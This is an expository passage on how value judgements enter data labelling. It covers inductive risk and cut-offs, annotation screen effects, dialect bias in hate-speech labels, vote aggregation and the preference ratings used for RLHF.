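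Nagel's "if" is still useful in a written finding, because readers can see what they would have to accept. It is harder to preserve in a dataset, where the definition is in a codebook and the column is labelled only "toxic". Anyone who downloads the table without the codebook loses the condition. Alexandrova's point about recurring choices also applies, because no definition of an insult covers every message that annotators will see.

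She warns that scientists who make mixed claims may impose a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may adopt a standard without noticing. She proposes that researchers state the value judgement openly, check whether their finding holds under the rival definitions, and, if it does not, consult the people affected.

The second step can avoid a lot of argument, but it often fails. Alexandrova cites a 2010 finding that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether money makes people better off depends on the measure. The step also fails for the health care programme, where the Black share of the selected patients depended on which of the three labels was used.

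Alexandrova's example of consultation is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which asked the public in 2010–2012 what a measure of national well-being should include. It settled many disputes by including as many indicators as was practical, from life satisfaction to life expectancy. A dataset's creators could similarly record insults, threats and obscenity in separate columns. If they need a single "toxic" column, they have to decide how to combine them, and some of the people they consulted will be overruled. Alexandrova accepts that such consultations are expensive and may not work.

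### Choosing a cut-off

People who agree on exactly what counts as abuse can still be unsure whether a particular message qualifies, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses, which is part of science itself. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists must judge when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Others had already pointed out that scientists choose what to study and have human prejudices. Rudner found these arguments weak, because a critic could reply that the choice of topic comes before the science and that good scientists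 keep their prejudices out of it.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. For a yes-or-no label, a short calculation shows how the costs of the two errors determine the cut-off. Let p be the probability that a message is abusive, cFP the cost of a false alarm and cFN the cost of a miss. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cFP, because it is a mistake only if the message is harmless. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × cFN. Flagging is at least as good as leaving it alone when the first cost is no greater than the second, which gives the rule

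flag when p ≥ cFP / (cFP + cFN)

The cut-off depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2; if the reverse is true, it is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A cut-off of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad, which is also a value judgement.

Suppose a program accurately estimates the probability that each of 1,000 messages is abusive: 90% for 100 of them, 60% for another 100, 30% for 200 and 5% for the remaining 600. About 240 are then abusive. The table shows the expected results of three cut-offs, giving the less serious error a weight of 1 and the more serious one a weight of 4.

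| Cut-off | Messages flagged | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss is worse | Total cost if a false alarm is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 190 | 30 | 310 | 790 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 50 | 90 | 410 | 290 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 150 | 610 | 190 |

Each cut-off is best for a particular judgement of how serious it is to miss an abusive message compared with labelling a harmless one abusive. The messages and the evidence stay the same, but the share labelled abusive ranges from 10% to 40% depending on the cut-off. Anyone who later uses the labels to measure abuse on the forum will also be measuring how its managers weighed the two errors.

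The rule also assumes that someone can put both harms on one scale. People who write harmless messages suffer from false alarms, while the targets of abuse suffer from misses. Saying that one miss is as bad as four false alarms trades one group's interests against the other's.

### The same rat livers, classified three times

Rudner wrote about when scientists accept a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that they take similar risks earlier, including when they record the data.

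Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave three groups of 50 female rats different doses for two years and kept a control group. Pathologists then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so for the paper industry in 1990. The three evaluations of the same slides produced different counts of rats with tumours. The team of seven used new categories meant to make classification clearer. They still disagreed, so they voted and described agreement among any four of them as a consensus.

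A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, which makes dioxins look safer and may lead to regulation that is too weak. Classing them all as cancerous will raise false alarms, and industry may have to pay for unnecessary precautions. Such choices have affected actual regulation, as when Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 evaluation.

Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not solve the problem, because they could tell from the slides which rats had been heavily dosed. The two higher doses had damaged the livers in ways visible under a microscope. Most of the borderline growths were also in those groups, so a habit of calling such growths cancerous, or of calling them not cancerous, would have pushed the result in a predictable direction. If borderline growths had been equally common at every dose, either habit would have shifted all the counts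 together and left the differences between doses roughly intact.

The changing counts are not evidence that anyone favoured whoever was paying, especially as the categories had changed too. Douglas's argument is about how the pathologists had to classify borderline slides. Each slide has to go into one column or the other, and even a pathologist who always picks the likelier answer treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

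Statistical tests involve the same trade-off, because a stricter significance level produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Larger groups of animals would reduce both, but Douglas reports that a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept hypotheses themselves.

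He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that tests on a sample had shown to be probably free of active virus, to some definite degree of probability. That degree might be high enough for a vet vaccinating a pet monkey, but not for a doctor vaccinating a child. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so a scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Reporting the probability instead lets each apply their own cut-off.

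Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and so has made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view. He also admitted that his account bears little resemblance to ordinary science. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

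Betz argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by making their uncertainty explicit and wording their findings carefully, as he thinks the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. They do not always need to give a probability, because a range, or a statement that something is possible, can be cautious enough that hardly anyone would dispute it.

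Critics reply that recipients of the findings need them in a usable form. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that even the IPCC has to translate its claims. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* argues that scientific advisers must make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because they have to communicate their results in a particular form.

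The ideal also has a political defence, which *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Bright, 2017) attributes to the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. He based it on the proper place of science in a democracy. People on opposite sides of a dispute about moderation have an interest in a count of abusive messages that neither side has skewed. Support for the ideal among philosophers nevertheless seems to have declined since 2000, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

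### What happens when a dataset must store one label

Jeffrey's vaccine example applies well to datasets, because people reuse them for purposes their creators never considered. A forum that fears missing threats may label every doubtful message abusive. If a second team uses those labels to train a program that bans people automatically, it inherits a cut-off suited to a much milder penalty. If the forum had instead stored the probability that each message was abusive, the second team could have chosen its own cut-off. This is a good reason to store probabilities where possible, and a model can learn from them as well as from ones and zeros.

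The share of annotators who vote "abusive" cannot substitute for the probability that a message is abusive. Suppose three annotators each think there is a 30% chance that a message is a real threat. If they all consider a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, their cut-off is 20% and all three press "abusive". If they consider the errors equally bad, their cut-off is 50% and all three press "not abusive". The table shows a unanimous vote in both cases, because each annotator applied a cut-off before the vote was recorded. To follow Jeffrey's advice, the forum would have to ask annotators how sure they are.

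Probabilities don't settle a disputed definition. "There is a 30% chance that the sender meant this as a threat" makes sense because the sender either did or did not, but "There is a 30% chance that this joke is offensive" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a standard of offensiveness. Alexandrova argues similarly that mixed claims in science would still depend on values even if nobody let values influence how much evidence to require. Jeffrey's defence can therefore remove the cut-off from a dataset, but not the choice of category.

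When a dataset stores only one label per item, its creators have already made a decision they could have left to others. They can limit the damage by stating the cut-off and keeping the original material. For example, pathologists could re-examine rat livers in 1980 and 1990 only because someone had kept the slides.

How much these value judgements matter depends on how the labels are used. The review *Inductive Risk* notes that, on one reading, the argument from inductive risk mainly affects cases where the practical consequences are foreseeable and withholding judgement is undesirable. Labels for moderation or medical screening clearly meet both conditions. Labels for basic research may not, though they can have indirect consequences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a prediction challenge in which low scores suggested that people's life outcomes are hard to predict. If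 researchers wrongly conclude this, governments may neglect useful tools, and if they wrongly conclude that life outcomes are easy to predict, governments may waste money on tools that harm the people they should help.

### What dataset creators write down

Stating value judgements openly is the first step in Alexandrova's remedy, and Rudner also thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about theirs. Scheuerman and colleagues checked how far the creators of computer vision datasets do this. They searched a collection of 50,694 papers for the datasets that researchers used, and identified 487. They chose the 13 with more than 4,000 citations each and a random sample of 100 others, which kept the proportions of datasets showing faces, bodies and other things. The 113 datasets had 114 publications, dating from 1994 to 2020. Scheuerman and colleagues recorded 95 details about each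 dataset and analysed the language the creators used to describe their work.

| Detail | How many reported it |
|---|---|
| Who the annotators were | 40 of 63 publications that used human annotators |
| The annotators' demographics | 5 of 63 |
| Whether the annotators were paid | 4 of 63 |
| The demographic diversity of the people shown | 41 of 100 datasets containing people |
| An ethics review | 5 of 100 |
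| Any consideration of privacy | 5 of 100 |

Many creators wrote much more about their equipment. The paper for one face dataset specifies 15 cameras, 18 flashes and the computers that controlled them. On average, 41% of a publication's paragraphs described the dataset, but most publications were either almost entirely about the data or hardly about it at all. Of the 114 publications, 97 presented a new algorithm alongside the dataset.

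Scheuerman and colleagues inferred four preferences from what dataset creators wrote and left out: efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over openness about one's own standpoint, and work on models over work on data. The first is clearest in a dataset of faces before and after plastic surgery. Its creators found that privacy concerns made such images very hard to obtain, so they took them from the web.

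The word "unbiased" appeared often in the sample, usually with little support. PASCAL VOC's creators called their well-known object recognition dataset very "unbiased" because it used personal photographs not taken for computer vision research. VAIS's creators avoided web photographs for their dataset of ships because people tend to upload attractive ones. Each group was trying to avoid a particular distortion, and avoiding one is little evidence of avoiding the other. In the sample, only the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark's creators explicitly connected demographic bias in data with discrimination.

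A few dataset creators were more careful about context. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for example, states that no single mix of faces is right for every purpose. By contrast, a team that built a dataset for guessing people's ages called its program "universal" because its images came from the internet.

The counts are stronger evidence than the four preferences. Dataset creators may have discussed details they did not publish, and a conference's page limit may explain some of the gaps. One of the three researchers did most of the coding. All three checked samples of each other's work but did not calculate a formal measure of agreement, and they acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently. Half of the sampled datasets date from 2011 or earlier, before most of the current proposals for documenting data.

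*Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024) looks more closely at what a claim of "diversity" would require. Most creators in the 2021 sample had applied the word to lighting, camera angles and types of object more than to people. *TEDI* (2025) lists questions for comparing the documentation of different datasets, such as whether it mentions an independent ethics review, an audit or separate measurements for different groups. Many of the questions are only about whether something is mentioned, so a "yes" does not show whether the creators chose well.

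## Annotation screens, instructions and annotators

Survey researchers have spent decades measuring how a questionnaire's design changes the answers, but machine learning researchers have paid little attention to the screens on which annotators work. *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) argues that the survey findings should carry over to annotation, because an annotation task looks much like a web survey, with a prompt and a fixed set of answers. The main differences are that annotators usually judge something outside themselves and answer the same question many times.

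### How the form changes the answers

To answer a survey question properly, people have to understand it, recall what is relevant, form an answer and fit that answer to the options. This takes effort, and people who want to finish take shortcuts. People also judge each item partly by what they have just seen.

| Effect | What people do | What it could do to labels |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Choose the first acceptable answer without weighing the rest | Boxes further down a list stay empty |
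| Acquiescence | Tend to say "yes" whatever the question | Yes/no questions record too many cases |
| Straightlining | Pick the option in the same position every time | Long runs of items get the same label |
| Motivated misreporting | Give answers that avoid follow-up questions | Labels that create extra work become rarer |
| Contrast | See an item as less like the ones before it | A mild insult looks harmless after a threat |
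| Assimilation | See an item as more like the ones before it | A mild insult looks worse after a threat |

Avoiding one of these effects can cause another. A "tick all that apply" list encourages satisficing. Separate yes/no questions make people consider every option, but they encourage acquiescence. Survey respondents also tend to skip instructions and leave definitions unopened, especially when they think they already know the word. If annotators do the same, a carefully written definition of "toxic" may have little influence on the labels.

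*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of these ideas on annotators, in which 1,007 people labelled the same 20 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Preliminary results in Eckman, Beck and colleagues' *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022) suggest a strong contrast effect. Annotators called one group of tweets hateful 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, and 33% of the time after seeing worse ones.

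Annotators also found hate speech in more tweets when they were asked about it first (46.6%) than when they were asked about offensive language first (39.3%). In the hate-first version, answering "yes" finished the tweet and "no" led to a second question. In the other version, "no" finished the tweet and "yes" led to the question about hate. Annotators who wanted to save a click would therefore have produced this difference, but the experiment cannot separate that motive from a plain order effect. The experiment used only 20 tweets, so the exact percentages mean little for other data.

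Larger datasets also show effects of order. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, examined three of them and found that an item's label or score depended on the preceding items, sometimes moving towards them and sometimes away. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), describes a further study in which annotators became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on. Showing each annotator the items in a different random order doesn't remove such effects, but it stops them from always falling on the same items.

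Some changes to an annotation screen have little effect. In the 2022 experiment, half the annotators had a "don't know" button, but they used it for fewer than 3% of their answers, and the distribution of labels stayed about the same. The people running a forum might therefore learn less than they hope from adding a "cannot tell" button, at least if their annotators are overconfident.

### Five layouts for the same tweets

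Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether such shifts affect the models that learn from the labels, which the 2022 experiment did not show. They used 3,000 tweets and 917 paid annotators in the United States. They assigned each annotator at random to one of five screen layouts and collected three sets of labels for every tweet in every layout. All the annotators read the same definitions and examples, and each labelled up to 50 tweets.

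The researchers then trained one model on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They tested all five models on the other 750 tweets, using the pooled labels from all the layouts. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive labels and the share of negative labels that a model gets right.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
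|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

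The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because annotators ticked one box and moved on, or because seeing both categories together made them think more about the difference. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is also the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. The hate speech box always came first, and the researchers regret not adding a sixth layout with the boxes reversed. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice applied each label less often when its category came in the second round. Fatigue could explain this, but the experiment did not test for it.

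The effect on the models was modest. Accuracy, averaged over ten training runs per layout, varied by three percentage points for offensive language and a little over two for hate speech. The models were versions of BERT, which is small by current standards.

The layout used to collect the test labels had a more visible effect on scores than the layout used to collect the training labels. Models for offensive language scored worse than average on labels from the single screen, while models for hate speech scored best on them. Models did not do best on test labels from their own layout, as they should have if each layout had trained its model to a distinct standard of what is offensive. A team could therefore see its score rise or fall after changing only the screen used for its test data.

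The models also agreed with one another more than the annotators did. Kern and colleagues compared the majority label for each tweet across layouts using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa on which 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for the hate speech labels and from 0.75 to 0.84 for the models' predictions. Training had apparently averaged out some of the differences. Some would have arisen even with identical screens, because two groups of three people will disagree. Kern and colleagues did not run any layout twice with separate groups, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement between layouts came from the layouts themselves.

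How much the layout matters therefore depends on the purpose of the labels. Someone training a classifier might ignore a difference of two or three points, but someone measuring how common hate speech is would find a quarter more of it with one layout than with another (33.5% against 26.8%). The effect may be smaller on ordinary tweets, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult ones. Annotators in an earlier project had disagreed on about 64% of the tweets in the sample.

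Kern and colleagues found that no layout was clearly better and suggest using several in the same project. Using several keeps a dataset from depending on the quirks of one layout, but it does not show which of the five rates of hate speech is right.

### Examples that annotators copy

Instructions usually contain a few worked examples. Survey researchers have found that examples remind people of things they might otherwise leave out, but that people who see only common examples tend to omit less common items. By the same logic, annotators who see only slurs as examples of hate speech might miss hatred expressed in polite language.

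The best evidence of copying comes from tasks in which workers write the items themselves. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 collections of questions that test how well models understand English. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a simple pattern of words, and about 61% of the questions workers then wrote followed it. In one collection about the duration of events, all three examples contained "how long", as did 88% of the questions workers wrote.

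"How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so workers might have used it without any examples. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. The usual pattern appeared in 68% of the duration questions with examples and 38% without. For the other task, the figures were 32% and 8%. Only ten students took part, but the results suggest that examples add considerably to a habit people already have.

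Such copying can make a model look more capable than it is. On DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers in a text, a model trained only on questions with the common pattern scored 75.7 out of 100 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. The same kind of model scored 78.9 on the rest after training on all the data, so those questions were not inherently harder.

When seven of the collections were used in full, the average gap was much smaller, at 56.4 against 52.4 for the T5 model. A larger T5 had a gap of only 1.4 points, and Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to the problem. But another model, BART, had a gap of about five points in both sizes.

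### Correcting a suggested answer

Some screens also show a suggested label, often from an AI model, for the annotator to accept or correct. This saves time but makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. When people had to supply the right figure after rejecting one, they made fewer corrections and accepted more errors.

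Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation, and these attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Every case in the task had a correct answer, so differences of interpretation cannot explain the results.

Agreement between annotators would not reveal such errors, because all of them may have accepted the same wrong suggestion.

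### Dialect and who the annotators are

A screen can also mislead by leaving out who is speaking. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 labelled tweets. They used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in African American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

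Models trained on these labels learned the association. Among tweets in the smaller collection that annotators had not labelled offensive, the model wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), so a developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the model worked better for those speakers. When the researchers applied it to 56 million other tweets, it gave the label "offensive" about twice as much probability for tweets in African American English as for those in English typical of white users.

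Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets and found a disparity in the same direction in each. These results alone do not show that annotators misjudged anything. The builders of Sap's smaller collection found tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, so its tweets in the dialect could be unusual. Sap and colleagues also had to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

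They therefore ran an experiment on the labelling itself, using 1,351 tweets from the two collections. One group of annotators saw only the tweet. A second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. Each group gave five answers per tweet to each of two questions. The table shows how often annotators answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

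| What annotators saw | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and a prompt about the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how offensive annotators thought a tweet could be to someone, but only the prompt about race significantly reduced how offensive they found it themselves. The wording of the question made a difference of similar size. Whether a label should record personal offence or possible offence to others is a value judgement.

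The experiment shows that the missing information affected labels, but it doesn't show that the lower figures are correct. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Ratings from people who speak the dialect would have been a better check.

Later research has linked annotators' labels to their own views. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 finding that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to label African American English as toxic and less likely to label language attacking Black people that way. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) found that political leaning affected how closely workers' labels for misogynistic tweets matched those of experts.

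The evidence on demographics is less consistent. Some studies cited in Beck's review found differences between men's and women's labels, while others found no meaningful difference. First language seems to matter more for hate speech, since non-native speakers in the 2022 experiment labelled fewer English tweets as hateful, even though all the annotators lived in the United States. This is a concern for the larger of the collections that Sap and colleagues examined, because 48% of its annotators lived in Venezuela.

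Even where such differences are real, they may explain little of the variation in labels. In the 2022 experiment, differences between annotators explained only 3% of it. Many datasets are also poorly suited to measuring these differences. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of offensive language, warns that many items will have labels only from members of majority groups, with no minority labels to compare them to.

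### Dividing up the error

A confusing tweet, a strict annotator and a tired one can all produce the same wrong label, but they call for different remedies. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt the equation for measurement error to separate them:

observed label = true label + item difficulty + annotator tendency + situation

Item difficulty is whatever makes an item hard for everyone. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. Annotator tendency covers lasting differences between people, such as expertise or strictness. The situation covers passing influences, such as hunger or noise, which can make someone answer differently on another day. When the labels are categories, the sum of these effects represents how strongly an annotator leans towards the correct answer, and a standard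 curve converts it into a probability.

The equation assumes that each item has one true label. Chew and colleagues relax this for tasks such as judging offensiveness, where annotators may reasonably differ:

annotator's true label = shared meaning + that annotator's interpretation

Annotators can still make mistakes under this version, but a mistake now means failing to express their own considered view. For example, someone who thinks sarcasm is offensive but overlooks it in a message has made a mistake, even if other people don't find sarcasm offensive.

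Testing this requires unusually detailed data. Chew and colleagues used 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each answer. Two months later, the annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them, and judged whether each made sense.

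The researchers used two definitions of error, a departure from a consensus label and an answer the annotator later rejected. Converting their estimates into probabilities shows how much the definition matters. Here, "harder" and "more error-prone" refer to a difference of one standard deviation.

| Definition of error | Typical item and annotator | A harder item | A more error-prone annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
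| Departs from the consensus | 18% | 32% | 23% |
| The annotator later rejects it | 7% | 8% | 21% |

Errors depended mainly on the item when answers were judged against the consensus, but almost entirely on the annotator when they were judged against that annotator's own later views. Compared with unambiguous items, ambiguous ones (those for which annotators had accepted more than one label) had nine times the odds of an error by the consensus standard, but about a third lower odds by the standard of annotators' later views. Annotators often stood by their answers to ambiguous items even though others disagreed.

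A third analysis looked at who accepted whose answers. Some reviewers were much stricter than others, some items drew more rejections, and certain pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasoning more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that this task fits the version with individual truths better than the one with a single truth.

By their own criteria, the evidence is more mixed. They had said that if there were individual truths, the variance between the people who wrote the labels and the variance between particular pairs would both far exceed the variance between items. But the variance was 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairs and only 0.02 between label writers. The large variance between reviewers (1.16) could reflect how readily each person rejects any explanation, rather than different views of what the sentences mean.

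The study also provides little evidence about passing influences, because its two "trials" were two ways of scoring the same answer and annotators did not label the sentences again from scratch. With only four annotators, one unusual person could have a large effect on the results. The researchers acknowledge that pairs of annotators may agree for uninteresting reasons, such as using the same rule of thumb. Still, the data show that treating all disagreement as random noise would be wrong even for a logic task, where people might expect a single right answer.

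### Merging the votes

Most datasets still end up with one label per item, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining the votes. Suppose each of three annotators independently flags an item with probability p. The chance that the dataset flags it is

- 1 − (1 − p)³ if any single vote is enough
- 3p²(1 − p) + p³ if a majority must agree
- p³ if all three must agree

| Chance that each annotator flags the item | Any | Majority | All |
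|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 78% | 35% | 6% |
| 70% | 97% | 78% | 34% |

If each annotator has a 40% chance of flagging an item, it will probably be labelled abusive when any one flag is enough and almost certainly be labelled harmless when all annotators must flag it, even though the annotators and their opinions are the same. The "any" rule suits someone who fears missing abuse, and the "all" rule suits someone who fears false accusations. Choosing a majority rule is also a judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a miss, though it may look neutral.

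Adding annotators to improve the data can also change what the labels mean, even if the definition stays the same. Going from three annotators to five raises the chance that the same item is flagged from 78% to 92% under the "any" rule, and lowers it from 6% to 1% under the "all" rule.

Majority voting can also hide the views of minorities. Suppose one in five people in a large pool of annotators recognises a certain phrase as a slur, and the rest see nothing wrong with it. If three people from the pool read each message, at least one will recognise the slur 49% of the time, but a majority will do so only 10% of the time. The dataset will then record most uses of the phrase as harmless. If the one in five are right, majority voting has discarded the better-informed votes. Having more annotators read each message would make this worse, because a larger panel would more reliably reproduce the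 majority's view.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

Machine learning has traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise. This assumption suits questions such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle, where a dissenting annotator has probably overlooked something and a model that learns the mistake will be worse. On this view, the remedies for disagreement are clearer instructions, better-trained annotators and a vote among annotators.

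A rival approach, often called perspectivism, treats disagreement on subjective questions as part of what the dataset should record. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) argues that it may be a mistake to assume that a piece of hate speech has only one universally acceptable label. If half of a community finds a joke hateful, either label alone would misrepresent the community's views. Perspectivists therefore prefer to keep every annotator's label, and some train models to predict how opinions will divide. Kern and colleagues likewise kept all three labels for each tweet when they trained their models.

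The experiments with screens are a problem for perspectivists who treat every vote as the annotator's real view. People's moral views presumably do not depend on whether two boxes share a screen, yet their labels did. Some recorded disagreement comes from the layout, the preceding item or the wish to finish. The findings on dialect and racist beliefs are hard to reconcile with the traditional view, because those differences follow a pattern, and voting would not cancel them if most annotators shared the same bias.

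Asking annotators the same questions again can help show why they disagree. Answers that change at random are probably noise, while answers that people repeat and can explain are more likely to reflect a real difference in interpretation. If difficulty explains most of the disagreement, Chew and colleagues recommend spending money on clearer items and instructions. If lasting differences between annotators explain it, they recommend recruiting a varied group, recording who gave each label and keeping the labels separate. Few existing datasets contain the repeated answers needed to tell which case applies.

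Consistency does not make a view worth following, however. An annotator who has misread the instructions may misapply them in the same way every time. The people with racist beliefs in the 2022 research may also have held steady opinions that they could explain, and a model trained to represent every perspective would learn theirs too. Keeping the votes separate lets later users decide whose to count, which matters equally when people rate AI systems' answers. But a forum must eventually delete a message or leave it up. Its managers will have to justify how they count the votes, either to the members whom the abuse targets if all votes count equally, or to everyone else if the targets' votes get extra weight.

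## Preference ratings used to train AI assistants

Companies that train AI assistants collect preference data, which are people's ratings or comparisons of AI outputs, and use them to train models towards what people favour. They rely on these judgements because nobody can write rules for a good reply to every possible request, but most people can choose between two replies.

### From a click to a model's behaviour

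The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. Next, they collect people's choices between pairs of replies and use them to train a reward model that scores replies. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

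A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the choices. If rA and rB are the rewards for replies A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the reply with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them. During training, each recorded choice incurs a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigned to that choice. The penalty is 0.13 for a choice with a probability of 88% and 2.13 for one with 12%, so training moves the rewards towards values that make the raters' choices likely.

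Lambert describes early projects in which raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint for a tie. The developers then reduced each rating to A or B, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. The preferred reply may also be bad, because a rater who sees two wrong replies can only pick the less bad one.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions in this process: that the rater has a preference, that the question captures it, and that merging the answers of raters who disagree recovers the truth. The formula gives no warning when one of these is false. Suppose 60% of raters choose reply A. The reward difference is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in each of these cases:

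- Every rater slightly prefers A and would choose it six times out of ten.
- 60% of raters firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B.
- 20% of raters firmly prefer A, and the rest have no view and choose at random.

A small reward difference describes the first case accurately. In the second case it hides disagreement, and in the third it makes a reply that everyone with an opinion prefers look only slightly better. Researchers who want AI systems to reflect a range of values have mostly worked on the second case. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first find out how often the third occurs.

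### People who answer without having a preference

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to questions on several political issues poorly predicted their answers to the same questions later. Psychologists have also found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind.

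Ghafouri and colleagues use this research to distinguish four kinds of response. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies. In each example, one person gave different scores to the same reply.

| Kind of response | What the rater does | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a view | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
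| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the reply or the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the instrument or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, perhaps a loosely formed one | A reply agreeing with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training and preserve differences between raters |

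To measure how common such conflicts are, the researchers used text embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a conflict if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs conflicted (19.9%). In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests, 240 of 673 pairs did (35.7%).

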